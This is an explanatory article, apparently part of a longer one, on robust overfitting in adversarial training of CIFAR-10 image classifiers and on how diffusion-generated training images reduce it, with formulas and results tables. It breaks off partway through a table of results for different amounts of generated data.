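# Diffusion-generated data as a remedy for robust overfitting

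## What is robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting is a decline in robustness that begins partway through adversarial training, in which an image classifier is trained on inputs altered to mislead it. Accuracy on altered test images rises, peaks and then falls for the rest of the run, while accuracy on altered training images keeps rising. The usual remedy has been to keep a copy of the network from near the peak. A newer one is to enlarge the training set with images from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The diffusion model is trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so this adds no outside data, yet in published runs the decline disappears once there are hundreds of thousands or millions of generated images. It is less clear whether the images remove the overfitting or only delay it beyond the longest runs tried.

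### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from one a classifier gets right, and that the classifier gets wrong. To a person the two pictures usually look the same. "Slightly" needs a number, and most work on the subject uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and under this limit an attacker may raise or lower each of them by at most 8. (The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest single entry, so the limit binds every value separately and lets all of them change at once. Some experiments use the ℓ2 norm instead, the perturbation's overall length, often with a limit of 128/255 on colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)

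The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

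Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of each image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

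Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. Add a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in that direction.
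4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

PGD-10 means ten repetitions. Training commonly uses PGD-10 with steps of 2/255, because ten steps of that size can move a colour value across the whole permitted range of 16/255. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. In the 2017 experiments, a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture trained on clean images reached 95.2% clean accuracy, 7.9 percentage points higher.

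Most of the networks in this research are Wide ResNets. In the notation of *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), WRN-n-k has n convolutional layers and is k times as wide as the original thin design, so its parameter count grows with the square of k. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) report in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Experiments with less compute tend to use ResNet-18, a smaller residual network.

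The best-known variant of adversarial training is TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective into a part for accuracy and a part for stability. In current notation the loss for one image is

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

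The cross-entropy term now applies to the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler term measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the image is perturbed, and the attack searches for the perturbation that changes them most. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. The usual value for CIFAR-10 is 6, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses it. The Kullback–Leibler term does not use the label $y$, so it can be computed on images without trustworthy labels.

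### Measuring robustness

PGD is also the most popular test of robustness, but it tends to overstate how robust a network is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces part of this problem to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if a damaging perturbation is nearby. PGD's fixed step size causes further failures.

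Their substitute, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that does not change when the network's scores are all scaled up together, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.
- Square Attack, which relies on random search and uses no gradients.

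AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The model from the study that named robust overfitting had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, which fell to 53.42% under AutoAttack.

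Robust accuracy measured with PGD-40 in one paper is not comparable to robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack in another, and a drop during training is meaningful only if both measurements use the same attack. Gowal and colleagues tracked robust accuracy during training with PGD-40 on 1,024 images, and ran a much heavier suite of attacks only on the finished model.

### The learning curve that turns

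In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a Wide ResNet of width 10 for 200 epochs. They trained and tested with PGD-10. They started the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

Just after the first learning-rate cut, the robust test error (the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack) fell to 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Robust test accuracy therefore dropped from 56.8% to 48.6%, and nearly the whole second half of the run made the network less robust. Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it didn't reveal the problem.

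The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives their ℓ∞ results, with errors in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
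| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row looks the most alarming but deserves the least weight. Rather than training a network from scratch, Rice and colleagues continued training a released robust model whose earlier training schedule they could not recover. Its error varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five, and its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%. The direction of the change is clear enough, but its size is less certain.

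On SVHN, the decline began before any cut in the learning rate, so a cut is not necessary to trigger it. The SVHN runs started at a lower learning rate, 0.01, which Rice and colleagues suspect was already below the level at which robust overfitting begins. Under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, the CIFAR-10 network lost less, 2.7 points. Robust overfitting also occurs with TRADES and with training on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step. It is distinct from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks learns to resist only those attacks and fails against PGD even on its training images.

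Others have since found the same pattern. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100 peaked at 54.17% and ended at 47.08%. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), Wei, Guo and Wang trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs and got their best result at epoch 108. They also compared perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that the decline was fairly mild at 2/255 and worse at larger limits. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

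Ordinary training rarely overfits this way. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks can memorize a training set even when its labels are random, and that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to generalize well from real labels. So practitioners got used to training large networks for as long as possible. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises that stopping early helps little when the labels are clean and the classes are separable, but is crucial when the labels are noisy. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), for example, 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomized, and a small convolutional network's test error fell, rose and then fell again during training. Adversarial training overfits on CIFAR-10 even with the original labels, though some explanations of robust overfitting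 involve a kind of label noise.

### Early stopping

The simplest defence is early stopping, which means using the network from the point in training when it performed best. In the textbook version, training ends once the error on held-out validation images has failed to improve for some number of epochs. Rice et al. and Gowal et al. instead ran the full schedule, measured robust accuracy on validation images along the way, and then used the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that had scored highest. This suits adversarial training because robust accuracy jumps when the learning rate is cut, and stopping when progress stalls could end training before the jump.

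Validation images must come from outside the test set. The "best" errors in the table above come from checkpoints picked on test data, which biases those errors downward. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used only those to choose the checkpoint. Their ResNet-18 then had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set.

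Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which the field saw as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its peak and got 42.3% under the same kind of PGD-20 attack. When they ran TRADES to convergence, its error rose to 50.6%. The released TRADES code trained for 76 epochs, ending one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, which amounted to early stopping.

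Gowal and colleagues rank the two methods differently. With early stopping for both on a WRN-28-10, and with their heavier suite of attacks, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 51.91% and plain adversarial training reached 50.80%. This difference of about one percentage point is smaller than the five or more points that either method loses when trained to the end.

### Attempts to do without early stopping

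Rice and colleagues then looked for a change to the training itself that would work as well. They started with the learning rate because the CIFAR-10 curve turns upward so soon after the rate is cut. Linear and cosine decay, a long series of small cuts over 500 epochs, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls all gave smoother curves. Each curve still turned upward, and its best point was worse than with the abrupt cut.

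One training setup seemed to avoid robust overfitting. With FGSM as the training attack and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the network reached its lowest robust error, 53.22%, at the end of training. But the network was undertrained with fewer epochs and overfit with more, so a run can appear free of robust overfitting simply because it stops before the overfitting starts.

Larger networks did not prevent the decline either, although they performed better throughout. Increasing the width from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the error at width 20 still rose seven points from its best value to its final one.

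To test regularization and data augmentation, they trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, tuned each method's settings, and evaluated with PGD-10. The regularization methods penalized large weights, using either their absolute values (ℓ1) or their squares (ℓ2). The augmentation methods were Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

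| Method | Best robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty, one in the main text and one in the appendix. Both are well above 46.9%.)

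Weak penalties and augmentations didn't prevent the overfitting, and strong ones constrained the network so much that it never became very robust. Mixup came closest to stopping the decline, but its curve was noisy and its final error was still two points higher than with early stopping. Combining early stopping with cutout or mixup barely improved on early stopping alone.

The last row of the table is a partial exception and the closest to using generated images. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, labeled by an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images. The smoothed robust test error stayed roughly flat late in training instead of climbing steadily. But the unsmoothed error ranged over almost ten points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled.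 The final average of 47.1% was therefore no better than early stopping on CIFAR-10 alone, although the best single checkpoint reached 40.2%.

That 40.2% is the lowest point of a jagged curve, chosen using test data, so it is probably partly luck. Even without that result, extra images clearly made networks more robust. Gowal and colleagues chose their checkpoints on separate validation images and used stronger attacks, and adding the same 500,000 photographs raised their WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. In 2020 the extra data had to come from outside CIFAR-10, and Rice and colleagues still needed early stopping to avoid the swings in the curve.

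### Two measures that are easy to confuse

"Overfitting" can mean that test performance falls as training continues, or that test performance is worse than training performance at a given point. Adversarial training produces both, and a remedy can stop the decline while leaving much of the gap between training and test performance.

The best-to-last drop is the highest test robustness at any checkpoint minus the test robustness after the final epoch. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses "best" and "last" in this sense, which has become standard. The robust generalization gap is training robust accuracy minus test robust accuracy at the same checkpoint. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also separates the two problems, treating low training error with high test error as one difficulty and the harm from continued training as another.

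Suppose two networks have the following robust accuracies, in percent. The numbers are invented.

| | Test, best checkpoint | Test, last checkpoint | Training, last checkpoint | Best-to-last drop | Gap at last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A, no remedy | 56 | 48 | 90 | 8 | 42 |
| Network B, with a remedy | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Network B has no robust overfitting as Rice and colleagues define it, and early stopping would not improve it. It still scores 20 points lower on new images than on its training images.

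Real gaps can be larger than that. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a Wide ResNet that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. To tell whether the network had been more robust earlier in training, one would need its accuracy on attacked test images throughout the run.

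A small gap between training and test performance does not guarantee a robust network. When Rice and colleagues made the ℓ1 penalty large enough, the training and test curves coincided and test robustness no longer declined during training, but the network was less robust than one they had stopped early.

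## How are generated images used in adversarial training?

The method grew out of work with real photographs, like the machine-labeled ones from 80 Million Tiny Images that Rice and colleagues tried. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had already added 500,000 such photographs to CIFAR-10, a hand-labeled subset of the same collection, and trained a network on the combined set with TRADES. The network's robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest of several gradient-based attacks, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. When they trained a network on the same images without perturbing them, its robust accuracy was 0%, so the extra images did not provide robustness without adversarial training.

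SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labeled images. Carmon and colleagues hid those labels and had a classifier supply new ones. Using the true labels instead raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Most of the benefit of the extra data came from the images, which made it reasonable to try images that no person had labeled.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) kept this recipe but replaced the photographs with the output of generative models. Later work follows roughly the same procedure:

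1. Train a diffusion model on the original training images.
2. Sample a large number of new images from it and store them.
3. Give each new image a class label.
4. Optionally, discard the images whose labels an ordinary classifier is least confident about.
5. Fill every training batch with a fixed mix of original and generated images.
6. Run adversarial training, usually TRADES, on the mixed batches.

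The first four steps happen once, before the robust classifier is trained. If a trained diffusion model is already available, they also take less compute than the adversarial training that follows. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), generating five million CIFAR-10 images took about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes per epoch, or 23 hours for 400 epochs.

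### Generating the images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the version called DDPM. During training they take an image $x_0$, pick a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and blend the image with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

$a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict $z$ from $x_t$ and $t$, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backward through all 1,000 steps. At each step it subtracts a little of the predicted noise, scales the image up slightly and, except at the end, adds fresh noise. The result is a new image that resembles the training data.

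DDPM is slow because every step requires running the network. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, redesigned training and sampling separately, and the result is EDM. Its sampler treats denoising as a differential equation in the noise level $\sigma$:

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x;\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

$D(x;\sigma)$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The sampler starts at $\sigma = 80$ and follows the equation down to zero, taking shorter steps as the noise gets weaker. At each step except the last, it averages the slopes at both ends (Heun's method), so it needs far fewer steps to stay accurate. EDM needs 35 network evaluations to generate a CIFAR-10 image. It adds no fresh noise during sampling, because doing so made the improved model's output worse on CIFAR-10. Karras and colleagues also concentrated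 training on intermediate noise levels, where the network has the most left to learn, and rescaled the network's inputs and targets to a constant size.

The usual measure of a generator's output is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They pass the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activations of a late layer. They then summarize each set by its mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$, and compute

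$$\text{FID} = \|m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_{\text{real}} + C_{\text{gen}} - 2(C_{\text{real}}C_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. On CIFAR-10, DDPM scored 3.17 and EDM 1.97. A class-conditional EDM, which takes the desired class as an input, scored 1.79.

FID compares two collections of images and does not grade individual ones. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied a text-to-image model for which more sampling steps improved a measure of individual image quality but worsened FID. About two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in Inception's feature space, which corresponded to simpler compositions than those in the reference photographs. FID's failure to track individual quality may matter less for training data, since a classifier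 needs a representative collection more than attractive pictures.

A more serious problem is that FID doesn't detect memorization. Researchers normally compute it against the training set, so a generator that copied its training images would get a nearly perfect score while giving the classifier nothing new. When Ho and colleagues used the test set as the reference instead, DDPM's FID rose from 3.17 to 5.24, although the test set's smaller size may explain part of the increase. To keep EDM from overfitting, Karras and colleagues trained it on geometrically transformed images. They also gave the network each image's transformation as an input, so that they could specify no transformation when sampling.

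### What counts as external data

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, separates models trained with external data from those trained without it. It puts classifiers trained on generated images in the group without external data, on the grounds that the generator's samples depend only on the classifier's own training set, the generator's design and random numbers. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, also had a practical reason to avoid external data. The curators of one such dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, had withdrawn it because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names.

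Wang and colleagues chose their CIFAR-100 and SVHN generators by FID, which relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so a little outside information does enter the process. But it only helps to pick among a few candidates, and is far less information than half a million extra photographs would add.

The label is harder to defend when the generator was trained on additional data, as in some TinyImageNet experiments but not the CIFAR-10 ones. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and Gowal and colleagues drew their images for it from a DDPM trained on all of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues generated a million images with each of two EDMs. Their classifier reached 23.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with images from the EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone, and 31.30% with images from the one trained on ImageNet. The two runs also used different mixing ratios, but the gap of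 almost eight points suggests that the additional photographs used to train the generator account for much of the improvement.

### Labels and filtering

The CIFAR-10 DDPM is unconditional, which means it generates images without being given a class, so the images have no labels. Gowal and colleagues gave them pseudo-labels, which are classes predicted by another model, in this case a WRN-28-10 that they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and that had 95.68% accuracy on the clean test set. They sampled until every class had 100,000 images, a million in total, and did not filter them further.

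The labels can be much less accurate than that and still be useful. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, a robust WRN-28-10 trained without generated images averaged 54.44% over ten runs under AutoAttack combined with a further targeted attack. Adding generated images raised this to 60.73% with the better labels and to 58.15% with labels from a classifier that had only 74.47% clean accuracy, so the poorer labels kept more than half of the gain.

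A class-conditional generator removes the need for a separate labeling step, because each image is labeled with the class the sampler was given, such as "frog". Wang and colleagues used class-conditional EDM with 20 sampling steps, or 39 network evaluations per image. This gave slightly more robust classifiers than unconditional EDM, but the class-conditional model also had a lower FID, so the labels may not be the reason.

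They still used an ordinary classifier, but as a filter. For CIFAR-10, they generated 500,000 images per class, scored each image by the confidence of a WRN-28-10 trained on clean images, and kept the top 100,000 in each class, or one million of the five million images. When they wanted more than a million, they skipped the filter and used everything the generator produced, with equal numbers per class.

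Confidence filtering complicates comparisons between set sizes. The filter removes ambiguous images as well as malformed ones, so the filtered million is not a random sample of EDM's output. Going from one million images to five million therefore changes which kinds of images are included as well as how many.

### Mixing the two sets

Gowal and colleagues write the training objective as a weighted sum:

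$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss on the original training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$. The second is the same loss on images from the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, with labels from the non-robust classifier $f_{\text{NR}}$. Setting the mixing factor α to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 0 trains on generated images only. The formula uses cross-entropy for simplicity, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used the TRADES loss in both terms.

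In practice, α is the share of each batch that comes from the original images, which Wang and colleagues call the original-to-generated ratio. The name is a little misleading, since 0.3 means three original images in every ten, not three for every ten generated. Pooling 50,000 original images with a million generated ones would give a share of under 5%, so at a ratio of 0.3 each original image appears much more often than each generated one.

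The best ratio is a compromise between the two kinds of images. Original images are real and correctly labeled, but there are so few that the network soon sees them again, while generated images are plentiful but less faithful. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* tuned the ratio for each generator on separate validation images. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues got their best clean and robust accuracy at 0.3. With five million, 0.2 was better than 0.3 in all three training setups they tested, but by no more than 0.2 points under AutoAttack, so the exact value matters little in this range. They used 0.3 to compare sets of different sizes, and 0.2 for the larger sets that gave their best CIFAR-10 results.

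Both groups also compared training on only generated images with training on only original images. A million diffusion images produced a more robust classifier than the 50,000 originals, even though the generator was trained only on those originals.

The rest of the training is conventional. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran TRADES with β = 5 and PGD-10, randomly shifted and flipped the images, and used a smooth cosine learning rate schedule. They used weight averaging and label smoothing in runs both with and without generated data, so the differences between those runs do not come from these two techniques.

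To choose checkpoints, they held out the first 1,024 training images and measured robust accuracy on them with PGD-40 after every epoch. The published EDM model they used had presumably trained on all 50,000 images, including the held-out ones, so some information about the validation images could reach the classifier through the generated images. That might slightly distort the choice of checkpoint, but it would not contaminate the test results.

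### Counting epochs and passes

Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 image draws, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set. At a ratio of 0.3, each epoch draws 15,000 times from the original images and 35,000 times from the generated ones, whether the generated set has 100,000 images or 50 million. If an epoch were a full pass through the combined data, as is usual, adding a million images would make it 21 times as long, and "400 epochs" would mean a different amount of training for every set size. Gowal and colleagues use the same definition and call these "CIFAR-10-equivalent epochs".

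With this convention, runs with the same number of epochs take the same amount of compute to train, which makes comparisons fair. A larger generated set does not lengthen training, but each generated image appears less often.

The average number of appearances, or passes, is easy to work out. Let $E$ be the number of epochs, $N$ the number of original images, $G$ the number of generated images and $r$ the original-to-generated ratio. The whole run makes $EN$ draws. Of these, $rEN$ fall on the $N$ original images and $(1-r)EN$ on the $G$ generated ones, so

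$$\text{passes per original image} = \frac{rEN}{N} = Er$$

$$\text{passes per generated image} = \frac{EN(1-r)}{G}$$

Without generated data, $G = 0$ and $r = 1$. Every original image then gets $E$ passes, and the second formula does not apply.

Take a run of 400 epochs with 50,000 original images, a million generated ones and a ratio of 0.3. Each original image gets 400 × 0.3 = 120 passes. Each generated image gets 400 × 50,000 × 0.7 / 1,000,000 = 14. As a check, 120 passes over 50,000 images and 14 passes over a million add up to 20 million draws, which is 400 × 50,000. (Holding out 1,024 images for validation changes the first figure by about 2%.)

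The table applies the formulas to settings that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| Generated images | Epochs | Ratio | Passes per original image | Passes per generated image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 1 | 400 | – |
| 50,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 140 |
| 500,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 28 |
| 1 million | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 14 |
| 50 million | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.28 |
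| 20 million | 2,400 | 0.2 | 480 | 4.8 |
| 50 million | 1,600 | 0.2 | 320 | 1.28 |

Each pass reuses the same images and labels, but the random shift and flip differ each time, and PGD computes a new perturbation for the current network.

From the first row to the second, adding 50,000 generated images doubles the number of distinct images and cuts the passes over each original image from 400 to 120. With 50 million generated images, a 400-epoch run at a ratio of 0.3 makes only 14 million draws from the generated set, so at least 36 million of those images are never used in training.

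## How many generated images stop the decline, and from which generator?

On CIFAR-10, somewhere between 200,000 and 500,000 images from a good diffusion model are enough to stop the decline in a 400-epoch run. The type of generator also matters, since a million images from either of two other kinds did not stop it.

### Diffusion images against other generated images

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi and colleagues started with real photographs. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES, cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through, and followed robust accuracy on test images under PGD-40. With CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy jumped at the cut and soon began to fall. When they added the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues had taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, the fall disappeared completely. (Rice and colleagues had added a similar set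 and still saw large swings between epochs.)

They then replaced the photographs with a million images from each of three generators, all of which had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set:

- BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator learns by competing with a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.
- VDVAE is a variational autoencoder. It learns to compress images into codes and to rebuild them, and it makes new images by decoding random codes.
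- DDPM is the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues.

They drew five million images from each generator and kept one million, using the confidence filter that Wang and colleagues later used. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting and kept accuracy stable after the learning rate cut. These runs did not use weight averaging, so it cannot explain the result.

BigGAN and VDVAE images still helped a little. With weight averaging and early stopping, BigGAN images raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a further targeted attack by 1.55 points and VDVAE images raised it by 1.07, compared with 6.29 for DDPM images. Generated images can therefore raise peak robust accuracy slightly without removing the need for early stopping.

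### A test of diversity

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that useful extra images have to differ both from the training images and from one another. To test this, they took 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbor among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. They measured distance with LPIPS, which compares images by their neural network features and so matches human judgments of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Ideally, a new image would be as likely to lie near a test image as near a training image. For real training images, the split was nearly even, with 49.81% of their nearest neighbors in the training set and 50.19% in the test set.

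The table gives the percentage of images whose nearest neighbor is in each place. CutMix, like Mixup, is a form of augmentation. It pastes a patch of one training image into another.

| Source of images | Training set | Test set | Same source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup | 95.93 | 0.32 | 3.75 |
| CutMix | 84.04 | 4.45 | 11.51 |
| VDVAE | 6.71 | 5.76 | 87.53 |
| BigGAN | 11.53 | 10.51 | 77.96 |
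| DDPM | 21.79 | 20.16 | 58.05 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12 | 29.20 | 40.68 |

Augmented images stay close to the training images they came from. Most BigGAN and VDVAE images have a different problem, in that they are closest to another image from the same generator. This could mean that the generator keeps producing similar images or that its images are all some distance from real ones, and the test does not distinguish between the two. DDPM images come closest to the real photographs.

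Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with features from Inception, the network behind FID, and added two more sources. One was StyleGAN2, a newer GAN. For the other, a deliberately crude source, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images in each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from it.

| Source of images | FID | Nearest neighbor from same source (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
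| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 60.73 |

Even the blurry images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, provided that 80% of each batch was original. The neighbor test ranks all five sources in the same order as robust accuracy. FID reverses the top two, scoring StyleGAN2 better than DDPM although StyleGAN2 yields the less robust classifier. But the three-point gap between StyleGAN2 and DDPM on the neighbor test seems too small to explain their 2.56-point difference in robust accuracy, since BigGAN and VDVAE are almost six points apart on the test and differ by only 0.48 points in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance between Inception features is an inaccurate measure.

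### Training on generated images alone

Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 classifier on generated images alone. With DDPM images, it reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, four points more than the same network trained on the original images. With BigGAN images, it reached only 43.34%.

They also attacked each network on 10,000 new images from the generator that had supplied its training data. The DDPM network's robust accuracy was 5.74 points higher on these than on real test images, and the BigGAN network's was 51.61 points higher. Adding these gaps to the test results gives a robust accuracy on generated images of about 64% for DDPM and 95% for BigGAN. The BigGAN network was less than half as accurate on real images.

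Gowal and colleagues call this gap overfitting to BigGAN's samples and suggest that low diversity makes those samples easy to classify. The gap reflects how much the generated images differ from real ones. Memorizing individual images cannot explain it, because the network had seen neither set of images before. The robust generalization gap, by contrast, compares training images with test images. The experiment also cannot show whether robust accuracy peaked early, because it varied the number of images and not the length of training.

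### From no generated images to 50 million

The most detailed evidence on quantity comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten amounts of EDM data. Every run lasted 400 epochs and used batches of 512 images, 30% of them original. They recorded each run's best and last-epoch robust accuracy.

For PGD-40, "best" is the highest test accuracy at any point in the run. AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, so its "best" is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on validation images. The best-to-last drop under AutoAttack can therefore be slightly negative. All accuracies are in percent.

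| Generated images | Best epoch | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | AutoAttack drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
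| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
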